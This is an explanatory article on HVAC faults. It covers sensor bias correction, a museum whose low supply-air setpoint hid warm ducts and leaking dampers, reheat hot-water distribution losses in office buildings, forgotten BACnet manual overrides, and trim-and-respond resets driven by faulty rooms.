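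In the five successful runs, the corrections came within about 1.4°F of the true error. The humidity sensors were harder to correct. The software missed an error of 10 percentage points, and it corrected an error of 20 points by only 13.5 and one of 30 by 25.5.

PNNL later extended the method to the supply air sensor. In *Self-Correcting Controls for VAV System Faults* (2011), Brambley, Fernandez and colleagues first measured how much the fan warmed the air in a healthy system, then checked for differences from that baseline while the cooling coil was off. They allowed for 2°F of error in each of the two sensors, so the apparent warming had to differ from the baseline by 4°F before the software reported a fault. The software detected a 5°F error but could not identify the cause, because the difference dipped just below 4°F during the diagnosis. With the allowance cut to 1°F, it corrected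 the same error by 4.1°F. It also corrected an 8°F error by 6.6°F.

This method works less well if the supply air sensor is already wrong when the software sets its baseline, because the baseline then includes the error. Salsbury and Diamond had the same problem in San Francisco.

There is less evidence from working buildings. Pritoni, Lin and colleagues noted in *From fault-detection to automated fault correction* (2022) that nobody had validated the PNNL methods in real buildings. Their field study tested seven kinds of automatic correction in four buildings, but none was for sensor bias.

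An inaccurate sensor also makes other faults harder to assess. In a field test involving the US Federal Aviation Administration, faulty temperature sensors were the most common problem that PNNL's diagnostic software first identified. PNNL found that they made the software's estimates of wasted energy meaningless.

### The museum that needed air at 51°F

In *Malfunction At The Museum*, the engineer Douglas Lucht (2014) describes an air handling unit at another art museum with a problem that correct sensors would not have exposed. When the museum wanted to renovate some offices, its facility manager warned that the unit serving them had never seemed to work. In some years the staff had started the chillers in March, with the outdoor air below 45°F. They had also installed extra cooling units in the problem areas and a small chiller to supply them.

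Starting a chiller in such weather is odd because outdoor air at 45°F should be able to cool a building by itself. Lucht first suspected that pulling all the air through the long, winding outdoor air duct might reduce the total airflow and leave the offices short of cooling. A contractor measured the airflow with the outdoor dampers at their minimum and then fully open, and found almost no difference. The duct did resist the flow, but the fan was running in a range where extra resistance had little effect on the airflow.

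The same measurements also showed that, with the outdoor dampers fully open, the fan supplied 22,000 cubic feet a minute but drew only 18,000 from outdoors. The other 4,000 was warm return air leaking through dampers that the controller had commanded shut. These dampers were 35 years old, and the pressure difference across them was large because the fan was pulling hard on the outdoor duct.

Lucht then went through the controls with a technician and found a supply air setpoint of 51°F, where about 60°F would have been normal. The technician said some areas were too warm unless the setpoint stayed around 50°F.

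Leaking reheat valves could have explained this, as they would warm the air on its way to the rooms. Lucht measured the air temperature on both sides of several reheat coils in the problem areas. With the valves commanded shut, the air did not warm as it passed through the coils, so this explanation failed too.

That left the ducts, so Lucht calculated how much the air should warm on its way to one of the problem offices, 90 feet from the unit. The total was a surprising 9°F. A short uninsulated section near the unit added 1.5°F, an 18-foot vertical duct left over from 1930 added more than 4°F, and the remaining ductwork added about 3.5°F. To test the calculation, Lucht shut off the water to the reheat coil and measured the air temperature along the route. Every measurement was within half a degree of the prediction. Air that left the unit at 51°F reached the office at 60°F.

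The old duct was poorly insulated and far too big for the 210 cubic feet of air per minute it carried. The air moved slowly, and the heat entering through the duct walls warmed a small amount of air. Doubling the airflow would have roughly halved the temperature rise.

### Why the chillers ran in cold weather

The warm ducts and the leaking dampers made each other's effects worse. The ducts forced the staff to choose a very low setpoint, and the leak made that setpoint harder to reach with outdoor air. Lucht calculated that the outdoor air had to be at 46°F or colder to produce a mixture at 51°F. Ignoring heat from the fan, this implies return air at about 73.5°F:

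(18,000 × 46 + 4,000 × 73.5) / 22,000 = 51°F

The same formula gives the warmest outdoor air that could meet each setpoint without a chiller:

| Supply air setpoint | Dampers that shut tightly | Dampers that leak 4,000 cubic feet a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 60°F | 60°F | 57°F |
| 51°F | 51°F | 46°F |

By this estimate, the lower setpoint was the larger problem. It reduced the limit by 9°F to 11°F, while the leak reduced it by 3°F to 5°F. On a 50°F day, even the leaking unit could have supplied air at 60°F without a chiller.

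Lucht's main repair was a booster fan in the outdoor air duct. It pushed air towards the unit, so the main fan did much less of the pulling that had drawn return air through the closed dampers. Lucht also had more air sent to the problem areas, which cooled them better and reduced the warming in the ducts. The museum could then start its chillers later in spring and stop them earlier in fall, and it abandoned the small extra chiller. It never replaced the old dampers. Lucht gives no figure for the energy saved and does not say whether the staff later raised the setpoint.

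### A changed target can hide a fault

The museum's staff had acted much like a second feedback loop. When people in the offices were too warm, the staff lowered the setpoint until the complaints became manageable. Their decisions compensated for the heat entering the ducts and masked the fault, just as an automatic cooling valve masks a leaking heating valve by opening. Once 51°F had become the accepted setting, nothing in the controller marked it as abnormal.

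Diagnostic software can have the same assumption built in. One rule in the tool that Castro and colleagues tested flags a chiller that runs when the outdoor air is cold enough to provide the cooling alone. The threshold is the current setpoint minus about 5°F for fan heat and uncertainty. With a setpoint of 60°F, the rule would have flagged the museum's chillers for running when the outdoor air was below about 55°F, but lowering the setpoint to 51°F would have dropped that threshold to about 46°F. Another of the tool's rules, which compares mixed air with outdoor air, could have found the damper leak on a cool day, but it would not have flagged the setpoint.

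A biased sensor and a lowered setpoint therefore need different checks. In the opening example, 55°F is the right target but the sensor reads wrong, and a second thermometer beside it would reveal the error. At the museum, a thermometer in the same place would have confirmed that the air was at 51°F. The useful check there was to measure conditions at the office and ask why anyone needed air that cold.

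A changed setpoint can also complicate a later repair. Suppose an operator notices cold rooms and raises the setpoint to 57°F to offset a sensor that reads 2°F too high. The air is now at 55°F, as the designer intended, although the reading and the setpoint on the screen are both wrong. If a technician then replaces the sensor and leaves the setpoint alone, the air will warm to 57°F, some rooms may become too hot, and people may well blame the new sensor.

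## Unmeasured reheat losses in an office building

Hot water loses heat between a boiler and the rooms, much as the air at Lucht's museum gained heat through the duct walls on its way to the offices. In *Quantifying energy losses in hot water reheat systems*, Raftery, Geronazzo and colleagues (2018) measured this loss and others over a year in an office building in the San Francisco Bay Area. They found that only 21% of the energy in the building's gas became useful reheat.

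The building dates from 1999 and has 11,000 square metres (about 118,000 square feet) of floor space on five mostly open-plan storeys. Gas boilers send hot water to reheat coils in 98 terminal units. The researchers had readings for every minute of the year. They looked for earlier studies of losses in this kind of system and found none.

The boilers in such a building are needed even in summer. According to a Department of Energy guide to minimising reheat, the central unit cools all the air enough for the hottest zone, which can leave it too cold for the others. On a day when most of the building needs cooling, the boilers may be running to reheat the air for a few rooms.

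### From temperature readings to heat

A heat meter on each of the 98 coils would have been expensive, so the researchers used readings that a modern BAS typically records anyway. They started at the boilers, where the water's flow and temperatures gave the heat supplied:

heat (Btu per hour) = 500 × flow (gallons per minute) × (T_leaving − T_returning)

The constant 500 is roughly the weight of a gallon of water (8.33 pounds) times 60 minutes. If 40 gallons a minute leave at 160°F and return at 156°F, the boilers are supplying 80,000 Btu an hour.

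The next step was to estimate how much of this heat the coils deliberately added to the air. Raftery, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Gas Consumption in Existing Large Commercial Buildings*, describe the calculation as they later applied it to another building. They selected the periods when a terminal unit was heating on purpose, with its valve open, air flowing and steady readings. They then compared the air leaving the terminal unit with the air leaving the central unit:

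reheat = 1.08 × airflow × (T_terminal − T_supply − baseline)

The baseline is the median difference between the two temperatures when the heating valve is shut, and it accounts for heat that the air picks up in the ducts. If a terminal unit passes 500 cubic feet of air a minute, the air leaves the central unit at 60°F and the terminal unit at 85°F, and the baseline is 2°F, then the reheat is 1.08 × 500 × (85 − 60 − 2), or 12,420 Btu an hour. The building's useful reheat is the total for all terminal units, and the distribution loss is the boilers' output minus that total.

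Subtracting the baseline also removes any constant error in the temperature sensors, because a sensor that reads 3°F too high does so whether the valve is open or shut. It does not remove errors in the airflow reading. If a valve leaks when shut, the leak raises the baseline, and the method counts that heat as a loss.

Raftery, Geronazzo and colleagues estimate the method's uncertainty to be at most 14%. If this is a proportional error in the reheat estimate, the true share of gas that became useful reheat was between about 18% and 24%. The bound covers measurement error in this building and does not indicate how much heat other buildings lose.

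### Where 100 units of gas went

The researchers reported that 79% of the gas energy was lost and that distribution losses were 44%. The 44% is a share of the heat leaving the boilers, not of the gas energy. The other 56% of that heat was useful reheat, equal to 21% of the gas energy, so the boilers must have delivered 21 / 0.56 = 37.5 units of heat for every 100 units of gas energy.

| Stage | Units of energy |
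|---|---|
| Gas burned | 100 |
| Lost at the boilers | 62.5 |
| Lost from pipes and leaking valves | 16.5 |
| Useful reheat | 21 |

The boilers therefore wasted much more than the pipes did. According to *Hot Water Heating*, a design guide (Cheng, Wendler and Raftery, 2024), the building's two boilers were greatly oversized and spent most of the year supplying less than 10% of what one of them could produce. A boiler that cannot run at such a low output has to switch on and off. Each time, it loses some heat as it blows unburned fuel out of the combustion chamber, and its casing loses heat all the time. The guide puts the boilers' average efficiency at about 33%, which is slightly lower than the table implies and far below the 80% to 90% at which boilers are generally rated.

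The 16.5 units in the next row combine heat from the pipes with heat from reheat valves that leak when shut. Subtracting the reheat from the boilers' output cannot separate these two sources.

The 21 units of useful reheat probably include some waste, because the method counts all intentional heating by a coil as useful, even if the room should not have needed it. For example, if an interior office is at 72°F, its people and equipment might give off 2,000 Btu an hour. If its terminal unit has a minimum airflow of 300 cubic feet a minute at 55°F, that air removes about 5,500 Btu an hour, and the coil has to put back 3,500. With a minimum of 130 cubic feet a minute, the coil would have to put back only about 400.

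Designers have traditionally set these minimums at 30% or more of the maximum airflow, which is often more than ventilation requires. Raftery, Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study of seven buildings in which correcting the minimums reduced gas use by 6% to 19% and occupants reported better comfort.

Some later accounts give the useful share as 17%. Cheng and colleagues use this figure for the share of heating *costs* that bought intended heat, so these costs presumably include electricity for the pumps. Energize Innovation's *Getting Out of Hot Water*, a web page about the follow-up project, applies the corresponding 83% loss to the energy that commercial buildings in general use for heating, but one building is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

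### Losses from a system with nothing broken

A fault loss comes from something broken or wrongly set, such as a valve that leaks when shut. A design loss is heat that a system wastes while every part works as its designers intended. The two need different remedies, and engineers will not find a design loss by searching for broken parts.

The design loss from pipes can be large. *Measured Space Heating Hot Water Distribution Losses in Large Commercial Buildings* (Raftery, Vernon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a foot of narrow pipe carrying water at 180°F loses about 10 Btu an hour, even with the insulation that the US energy standard requires. With 0.03 feet of pipe per square foot of floor, the loss is 0.3 Btu an hour per square foot, which equals the average distribution loss in the 2018 study. The match may be a coincidence, since real pipes vary in size and temperature and often have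 bare valves and fittings. But the calculation shows that pipes can lose this much heat without any leaking valves.

The same researchers tested seven large Californian buildings. They shut down the air handling units, commanded the heating valves shut where they could, and kept the hot water circulating at its usual temperature. The distribution loss was the heat needed to maintain that temperature once conditions were steady. The median loss was 1.2 watts per square metre (0.37 Btu an hour per square foot), with a range of 0.8 to 2. In the five buildings with long-term records, the loss was 6% to 60% of the year's heating energy.

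Individual results could be wrong by as much as 50% in the buildings with older instruments. The water cooled by only 1°C to 4°C as it circulated, so a small sensor error made a large difference. In three buildings, some valves also opened during the tests, but excluding those buildings lowered the median only to 1.0.

*Heating Hot Water Distribution Heat Losses* (Vernon and colleagues, 2024) reports a more detailed study of an office and laboratory building in Davis. The measured loss was 4.4 watts per square metre with every reheat valve commanded shut and 3.2 with one valve open, though opening a valve should not reduce the loss. The building also appears to be one of the seven in the earlier tests, where no building lost more than 2 watts per square metre. Whole-building figures like these are therefore best treated as rough.

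Vernon and colleagues also studied a single branch of pipe serving nine terminal units, excluding the effect of leaking valves. Over two months of the heating season, BAS readings showed that only 40% of the heat entering the branch became intentional reheat. The figure was 49% using separate calibrated temperature sensors, and 42% when the airflow readings were also corrected. The branch therefore lost more than half of its heat even without leaking valves, and the building's own sensors were good enough to detect the loss.

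Raftery, Cheng and colleagues studied a classroom building at California State University, Dominguez Hills. In 2022 its hot water system received 137,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and delivered 76,800, or 56%, as intentional reheat, the same share as in the Bay Area office. The monthly share varied from 14% to 65% and was higher in winter, when the rooms needed more heat. The building was also one of the seven in the shutdown tests. Those tests put its loss at 0.37 Btu an hour per square foot, compared with 0.43 from the year's records.

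### When repairs make the percentage worse

Another of the seven buildings appears to be the Bay Area office from the 2018 study. By the time of the test, new reheat valves and control software had greatly reduced the rooms' demand for heat. Distribution losses were about 60% of the building's annual heating energy, compared with 44% in the original study. The methods differ, but the share lost should rise as demand falls, because pipes lose about the same amount of heat however little the rooms need. Anyone judging the building by that percentage would think the improvements had made it worse.

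The hot water in this building also ran day and night, although the air handling units stopped at night. The staff kept the pipes hot because the joints leaked when they cooled and contracted. For more than half of their operating hours, the boilers were only replacing heat lost from the pipes. This heat loss came from the system's design, but the staff's workaround for the faulty joints made it continuous.

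Cheng and colleagues suggest that the habit of running boilers continuously for fear of leaks can outlast the problem. A major manufacturer of pipe couplings introduced a more heat-resistant gasket in 2004, after reports of leaks in systems that had cooled down. Operators of newer buildings still run their boilers this way, possibly because they or their teachers learned the trade in older buildings.

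Using hot water for reheat is a design choice, and whether it saves money over electric reheat depends on how much of the gas becomes useful heat. At the 2024 rates for one building in the follow-up project, gas cost about $15 per million Btu and electricity about $70. If only 21% of the gas becomes useful reheat, the useful heat also costs about $70 per million Btu. This comparison leaves out the utility's separate charge for peak electricity demand. Raftery, Geronazzo and colleagues concluded that electric coils with a small set of solar panels would have cost less to install and run in their building, but California's energy code prohibited electric reheat.

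### What the retrofits saved

The 2024 project tried to reduce these losses in two other Bay Area office buildings, of 120,000 and 110,000 square feet. The team replaced the single old boiler in each with two smaller, more efficient ones, and used temperature sensors at the terminal units to find leaking reheat valves for repair. It cut the total minimum airflow in each building from about 36,000 to 20,000 cubic feet a minute. It also let the hot water temperature, previously a constant 180°F, fall with demand, and kept the boilers off when the air handling units were off.

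To estimate the savings, Raftery, Cheng and colleagues compared daily gas use before and after the work at the same outdoor temperatures, treating working days separately from weekends and holidays. Annual gas use fell by 69% in one building and 71% in the other. In 2023 the new boilers transferred 82% and 88% of the gas energy to the hot water, below their 90% rating.

The team had hoped to introduce the changes in stages and measure the effect of each, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented this. The result shows that most of the gas use was avoidable, but not how much of the saving came from repairing faults and how much from better design.

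In a college building from 2020, the team changed only settings and software. One setting was a fault that forced an air handling unit to use only outdoor air. Others were higher than necessary, such as the minimum airflows, which the team reduced from an average of 22% of the maximum to 13%. Heating use fell by 22%, saving about $8,000 a year, but the fans used about $3,500 more electricity. The chiller failed during the study, so the researchers could not tell whether savings on cooling offset the fans' extra electricity use.

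### Why the rooms and boilers looked normal

Heat lost from the distribution pipes may not affect a room's temperature, because each thermostat opens its reheat valve until the room reaches its setpoint. The pipes often run through the space above the ceiling, where return air carries their heat back to the air handling unit. The heat is then either exhausted outdoors or, in warm weather, removed by the chiller, which uses more energy.

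The heat is also spread thinly. In the 2018 building, it came to 0.3 Btu an hour per square foot, about a third of what plugged-in equipment typically gives off in an office. Over the whole building for a year, that adds up to about 310 million Btu, nearly three times the estimated waste from the museum vault's leaking valve.

The boilers' controls respond to water temperature. If the water is hot and the burner starts whenever the temperature drops, an operator has little reason to suspect that most of the gas energy is being wasted. The gas bill gives a total, but the operator can't use it to detect the waste without knowing what the total should be. An energy model may not help, because ASHRAE 90.1, the US standard for such models, specifies that "piping losses shall not be modeled".

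Heavy gas use in summer is a useful warning in an office with no kitchen or laboratory. A heat meter beside the boilers' gas meter would have given more specific evidence. In the 2018 building, it would have shown about 37 units of heat leaving the boilers for every 100 units of gas, and heat still leaving them at night, when almost every reheat valve was shut. Someone would still have had to estimate the reheat at each terminal unit to find out how much of the daytime heat reached the rooms.

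Raftery, Cheng and colleagues found that working gas and heat meters were extremely rare on older boilers, so they installed a pair at a Los Angeles transit agency's office. The boiler there was rated at 84% efficiency, but its median efficiency over 52 days in late summer and autumn was 50%.

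## Manual overrides that nobody releases

The staff who kept hot water circulating all night because their pipe joints leaked when they cooled were working around a fault by hand. Operators often do this with a manual override, a human command that replaces the automatic one until someone releases it. An override can hold a valve or damper in one position, a fan at one speed, or a setpoint at one value.

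Operators often use overrides to troubleshoot or as a temporary fix, according to *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software* (Granderson, Velmurugan et al., 2026), a conference paper from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. For example, a technician may command a damper fully open to see whether it still moves.

Other overrides follow a complaint. In *Are Your HVAC Controls Helping or Hurting?* (2015), an article in the trade magazine *Buildings*, Kevin Callahan of the controls company Alerton describes a manager who overrides a room's temperature range because an occupant is too hot, then forgets to restore the original setpoint. This wastes cooling energy. Nobody complains once the override is no longer needed, because the occupant is comfortable and the bill for the whole building doesn't show the extra energy separately.

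*Can We Fix It Automatically?* (Lin, Pritoni and colleagues, 2020) treats an unreleased manual override as a distinct fault. It defines the fault as an operator unintentionally failing to release a command they meant to be short-term.

### How the command persists

Many building automation systems use BACnet, a communication standard that lets equipment from different manufacturers exchange readings and commands. Several people and programs may try to control the same valve. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule program, a facility manager and a service technician.

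BACnet resolves conflicting commands with a priority array, a set of 16 numbered slots for each point that accepts commands. The equipment follows the command in the lowest-numbered filled slot, which has the highest priority. If every slot is empty, it uses a default value stored with the point.

Manufacturers assign the slots in similar ways. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) puts life safety at 1 and 2, critical equipment control at 5, operator overrides at 8 and ordinary commands at 16. A chilled water valve that an operator has overridden to 40% open might have these entries:

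| Slot | Source of the command | During the override | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life safety, such as an emergency shutdown | Empty | Empty |
| 5 | Critical equipment, such as frost protection | Empty | Empty |
| 8 | Operator | 40% open | Empty |
| 16 | Automatic control | 100% open | 100% open |
| | **Command the valve follows** | **40% open** | **100% open** |

The automatic program can keep writing to slot 16, but its commands have no effect while slot 8 contains a value. The array's rules include no time limit, so the operator's command can stay in force indefinitely.

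To release the override, someone has to empty the slot by writing the special value NULL at the same priority, according to *Command prioritization* from the controls manufacturer Beckhoff. An operator who instead types 100% into slot 8 moves the valve to the right position for the moment but leaves the override in place. A command with no stated priority goes to slot 16 and has no effect on the valve, because slot 8 takes priority.

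Emptying slot 8 may not end the manual override. In the example set-up in Beckhoff's *Priority controller*, a command from the operator's workstation has priority 8, and a command from the control cabinet beside the equipment has priority 7, which outranks it. If a technician has used the cabinet, the equipment will keep following the cabinet's command after the workstation's command is cleared.

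BACnet also has a setting called Out_Of_Service, which disconnects a point's value in the software from the physical device or calculation that normally goes with it. Technicians use it for testing. For example, a technician can take a temperature sensor out of service, type in a reading of 72°F and see how the controls respond. If the technician forgets to restore the sensor, the control loop will keep acting on 72°F whatever the room's temperature. A search for commands in slot 8 would not find a sensor left in this state.

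Software that looks for forgotten overrides has to be adapted to each building because control systems record overrides differently. Lin and colleagues found that some systems use the priority array and others a simple flag, with 1 for manual and 0 for automatic. Pritoni and colleagues released overrides through the Out_Of_Service setting in their 2019–2021 trial, for which they created the override faults themselves.

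### One forgotten command through three seasons

An override can be harmless on the day an operator makes it and expensive six months later. Suppose an air handling unit moves 10,000 cubic feet of air a minute, with a supply air setpoint of 55°F and return air at 72°F. On an April day when the outdoor air is 55°F, a technician tests the dampers by overriding them so that the unit takes in only outdoor air. The test succeeds, and the technician leaves without releasing the override.

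The mistake has no effect that day. Outdoor air at 55°F can meet the setpoint without heating or cooling, so the automatic program would also have used outdoor air alone. A technician who came back to check the temperatures would find them normal.

By July the outdoor air is at 90°F, and the automatic program would cut its share to a minimum of, say, 20%. The mixed air would then be at 75.6°F. With the override in place, the air reaches the cooling coil at 90°F, and the coil has to remove another 14.4°F:

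1.08 × 10,000 × 14.4 = about 156,000 Btu an hour

In January, with the outdoor air at 20°F, the program would mix about 33% outdoor air with 67% return air to get 55°F, without using the boiler or the chiller. The override leaves the boiler to warm all the air from 20°F to 55°F:

1.08 × 10,000 × 35 = 378,000 Btu an hour

The energy prices and efficiencies assumed for the museum vault give these costs:

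| Outdoor air | Automatic outdoor share | Overridden outdoor share | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55°F | 100% | 100% | None |
| 90°F | 20% | 100% | About $1.30 an hour |
| 20°F | 33% | 100% | About $4.70 an hour |

Over a 12-hour working day, the override costs about $16 in July and $57 in January. The July figure leaves out the cost of removing moisture.

As long as the coils have enough capacity, the supply air stays at 55°F all year, so the override is a masked fault, like the vault's leaking valve. The first obvious symptom might come on a freezing morning, when air far below 32°F reaches a water coil and the frost protection shuts the unit down. Frost protection can still close the outdoor damper because its command, at priority 5, overrides the operator's forgotten command at priority 8.

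### The chilled water valve

Granderson and colleagues describe an override with quicker effects. On August 1, a unit could not cool its supply air to the setpoint even with its chilled water valve fully open. Shortly after 2 PM, an override partly closed the valve, which reduced the cooling. By about 9 AM the next day, diagnostic software had identified the override and an operator had authorised its release. The valve returned to fully open and the supply air became cooler.

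The override lasted about 19 hours. The paper does not report how many of those hours the unit ran, and it gives no energy figures for any of its tests because they typically lasted only hours or days.

In the damper example, the heating and cooling coils could mask the fault by compensating for the wrong mixture of air. This override acted on the valve that would have compensated, so the error appeared in the supply air reading. But that reading had already missed its setpoint before 2 PM, so any alarm on it may already have been active. In that case, the override would not have set off a new one.

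Releasing the valve also did not solve the original problem. The unit had not cooled enough even with its valve fully open, perhaps because of warm chilled water, a dirty coil or a weak pump. Granderson and colleagues report that the release lowered the supply air temperature, but they do not say whether the air reached its setpoint.

It is unclear whether this override was forgotten or staged, because the paper does not state who set it or why. Some evidence suggests a test. The same paper describes a schedule fault that the testers created on purpose, and the override faults in the laboratory's earlier trial were all artificial. Casillas, Granderson and colleagues (2024), in *Innovating the next generation of commercial smart building software*, also explain that the laboratory gives its partner companies guidance on the "staging of a test".

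On the other hand, a tester would have little reason to choose a unit that was already failing to cool, and might hesitate to make its occupants hotter in August. The paper states that the schedule change was deliberate but doesn't say this about the valve override. An operator could have overridden the valve for a practical reason, such as leaving more chilled water for other units.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's slides from four years earlier, *Transforming building operations with new self-correcting controls technology* (2022), show a similar release in a mid-size office building. Software from the company Clockworks identified an override on a chilled water valve, a user acknowledged that it needed correcting, and the valve returned to normal operation. This could be the same event, but the slides do not show who set the override either.

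The August case is therefore good evidence of what an override can do to a struggling unit and how software can help remove the override. It is weak evidence that operators forget overrides, since even if this override was real, someone released it within a day.

### How many overrides there are

People who work with building controls consider forgotten overrides common but seldom give numbers. One of the three software companies working with Lin and colleagues chose to develop an override correction because "widespread and improper use of manual override" was a very common issue for its clients. The company sees many buildings, but it also sells software to fix such problems, and the paper gives no count.

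*Improving Commercial Building Operations through Building Re-tuning* (Katipamula and Fernandez, 2020) presents PNNL's in-person review of the controls in 151 buildings. "Remove Manual Overrides and Enable Automatic Control" is measure A30, one of 39 possible improvements to air handling units. The review's written summary of common problems mentions poor schedules, faulty sensors and missing resets, but not overrides.

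*Prevalence of typical operational problems and energy savings opportunities* (Katipamula, Underhill and colleagues, 2021), a related journal article, reports in its abstract that the 20 most common opportunities each applied to between 23% and 74% of the buildings. The abstract gives no separate share for measure A30. Such a share would count buildings rather than overrides, so a building with one forgotten command would count the same as one with fifty.

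None of these works gives a typical duration or cost for real overrides, and durations in particular seem poorly documented. PNNL's statement that energy savings persist better when overrides are "limited and short-lived" is advice about good practice, not a measurement of how long overrides usually last.

Counting overrides should be fairly easy where a system uses priority arrays, because software can read slot 8 for every valve, damper and fan. Measuring how long they have lasted is harder because the array doesn't record when each command began. That time has to come from a log of operators' actions or a history of the array.

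A single count would also give a misleading picture of typical overrides. Suppose a building's operators make 100 overrides a year that each last one day, and two that last all year. On an average day, a count would include about 0.3 short overrides and both long ones. Almost 90% of the overrides counted would be year-long, though these make up only 2% of the year's total. The count would be a better guide to waste than to operators' habits, because the two forgotten overrides last 730 days in total and the other hundred last only 100.

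The cost of an override can depend on the weather as well as on how long it lasts. The damper override in the worked example costs nothing in some weather and $57 a day in other weather. An estimate for a real building would need hourly values for both each override and the automatic command it displaced.

### Expiry times and lists

The most direct remedy is to give every override an expiry time. The operator sets a duration with the command, and the system clears the slot when the time is up. A 24-hour limit would have ended the technician's damper test in April, before it cost anything.

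The right time limit for an override depends on the job. The override on the chilled water valve lasted about 19 hours, so a 24-hour limit would not have shortened it, while a four-hour limit would have ended it soon after 6 PM. But four hours is too short for a repair that must wait a week for a part, and an operator who has to renew the same command several times a day will look for a way to make it permanent.

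Granderson and colleagues recommend that software monitor the priority array and flag any override that has lasted longer than a set threshold, but that the building's staff have the final authority to release it. They do not recommend a particular number of hours for the threshold.

They do recommend a strict limit on commands from software. An outside program that continuously adjusts a building's setpoints should, they advise, also send a regular "heartbeat" signal, most commonly every five minutes. If the signal stops, the building automation system returns to its own control program. A lost connection therefore ends the outside program's control within minutes, whereas an operator's command can stay in force indefinitely, even after the operator has gone home or left the job.

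A list of active overrides is less drastic than an expiry time because it leaves every command in place. It is most useful when it includes the reason for each override. Callahan, in the Buildings article, says nearly all control packages record what each user does, so a manager can trace an override if each staff member has a separate login. Some products also require a comment before they accept the command. An entry such as "changed at the occupant's request" helps the next operator judge whether the reason still applies. Callahan also suggests letting only a few trusted colleagues change settings, though this could delay an urgent override when none of them is on duty.

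A list of overrides is useful only if someone reads it, and an operator who finds 60 entries with no explanations may reasonably be afraid to release any of them. Katipamula and Fernandez note that operators need to know they have the authority to make minor changes without risk of reprisal, and this surely applies to cancelling a colleague's command.

### The case against automatic release

Software could also release old overrides without asking anyone. Pritoni and colleagues describe a product with an option to skip the approval step once a building's manager trusts it. This would release overrides in buildings where nobody has time to read the list.

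The main objection to having software release overrides is that some are there for a good reason. An operator may hold a heating valve slightly open because a frost sensor has failed and the coil could freeze. If software releases the valve on a cold night, the repair could cost far more than the wasted heat. In Beckhoff's example set-up, frost protection outranks both the operator and the automatic program, so it still works after an override is released. But it can't protect the coil if the frost sensor has failed.

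An override may also be a workaround for a fault that nobody has repaired. At Lucht's museum, software that "corrected" the 51°F setpoint to the more usual 60°F would have left the offices too hot. In the other building, the hot water that ran all night would have looked like an obvious error in a schedule. Both staff commands wasted energy, but cancelling either one without repairing the underlying fault would have caused a different problem.

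Releasing an override can also cause problems. During the override, the integral term in the control loop may keep growing because the loop cannot correct the error. Unless the controller guards against this, the valve may jump to an extreme position on release and take some time to recover. If no automatic program has written a command to a lower-priority slot, the equipment will go to its stored default, which may not suit the weather.

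An approval can also go out of date. If an operator approves a release on Monday but a network fault delays the command until Thursday, someone may have made a new override for a new reason in the meantime. One of the companies working with Lin and colleagues dealt with this by reading the point's current value just before the release and cancelling the release if the value had changed. This check would miss a new override with the same value. Pritoni and colleagues describe another safeguard, in which the correction command expires if it is delayed too long.

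Building operators have been wary of giving outside software this kind of control. When Casillas and colleagues tested automatic setpoint corrections at a large courthouse in Washington, DC, they found that managers responsible for many buildings welcomed the changes, but the on-site operators were apprehensive. The operators wanted to know whether the building's own log would record the software's commands and what priority those commands would have. The team tested only rooms that were unoccupied at the time, then restored the original setpoints because the staff preferred them.

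In 2022, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported a similar division among one software company's customers. Most wanted automatic correction as soon as possible because they lacked the staff to fix faults themselves. Others wanted assurance that they would not have to use it, and mentioned cybersecurity, regulations and their own procedures for approving changes.

Automatic release is much riskier for some overrides than for others. If an operator has changed an office's temperature setpoint after a complaint, releasing the override the next morning risks little more than a second complaint. If the override affects frost protection, a central fan or a boiler, it is safer for the software to send a reminder and leave the decision to someone who can inspect the equipment. A reminder before each heating and cooling season would also be worthwhile for dampers, since an override that cost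 nothing in April can be expensive by July.

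## Faulty rooms that drive a hospital's air supply

If a building's central air handling unit adjusts its setpoints according to requests from the rooms, one room with an overridden damper, a leaking reheat valve or a thermostat set too low can affect the whole building. The usual rule for these adjustments, trim and respond, comes from Guideline 36, ASHRAE's collection of standard control sequences. In 2025 a hospital in Glendale, California, adopted a version of this rule along with software that ignores requests from rooms it identifies as faulty. At another site that summer, the same kind of software started ignoring requests from rooms that really were short of air.

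### The rule in general form

Trim and respond works the same way for supply air temperature as for duct pressure. If the number of requests (R) is no more than the number it ignores (I), the setpoint moves one step towards saving energy. Otherwise it moves (R − I) steps the other way, up to a cap. Saving energy means lowering the duct pressure or raising the supply air temperature, since warmer air needs less cooling and reheat.

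An update to the guideline (ASHRAE, 2024) gives starting values for the rule that sets supply air temperature. The rule ignores a set number of requests, I. When there are no more than I requests, the setpoint rises by 0.2°F every two minutes. Otherwise it falls by 0.3°F for each request above I, up to 1°F at a time. If I is two, five requests lower the setpoint by 0.9°F and 20 lower it by 1°F.

A room in greater need sends more requests. According to ASHRAE, a room sends one request for colder air when its cooling command rises above 95%, and stops when the command falls below 85%. It sends two if it has also been 3°F too warm for two minutes, and three if it has been 5°F too warm. For duct pressure, a room sends three requests if its damper is almost fully open but it is getting less than half the airflow it should get.

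An earlier version of the rule trimmed the setpoint at every step, even when it was also responding to requests. ASHRAE (2019) changed this because the trim and the response could cancel each other out. If both were 10 pascals and R was one more than I, the pressure would not change even though too many rooms were short of air.

### How one room can pin the setpoint

Suppose the supply air setpoint can vary between 55°F and 65°F, and the rule ignores the first two requests. A reheat valve in one office leaks so badly that the office stays 5°F too warm no matter how cold the supply air is. The office sends three requests, one more than the rule ignores, so the setpoint falls by 0.3°F every two minutes. It goes from 65°F to 55°F in 68 minutes and stays there.

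The other rooms may now be getting air 10°F colder than they need. If the rooms at their minimum airflow take 10,000 cubic feet a minute between them, the extra reheat is:

1.08 × 10,000 × 10 = 108,000 Btu an hour

Some older resets are even more vulnerable. In *Fault "Auto-correction" for HVAC Systems*, Lin, Pritoni and colleagues (2021) describe one in a Berkeley building that set the duct pressure by the most open damper among about 80 terminal units. A single stuck damper could keep the pressure at its maximum all the time.

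Ignoring more requests protects a system from rogue zones but makes it slower to help rooms with a real need. ASHRAE's original default was to ignore two requests, and designers seldom changed it, even for large systems. The 2024 update suggests ignoring a number of requests equal to 10% of the zones, or none if the zones are critical. A building with 100 zones would then ignore ten requests, so it would take four rooms like the leaking office to pin the setpoint. But ten slightly warm rooms could also send one request each without any effect.

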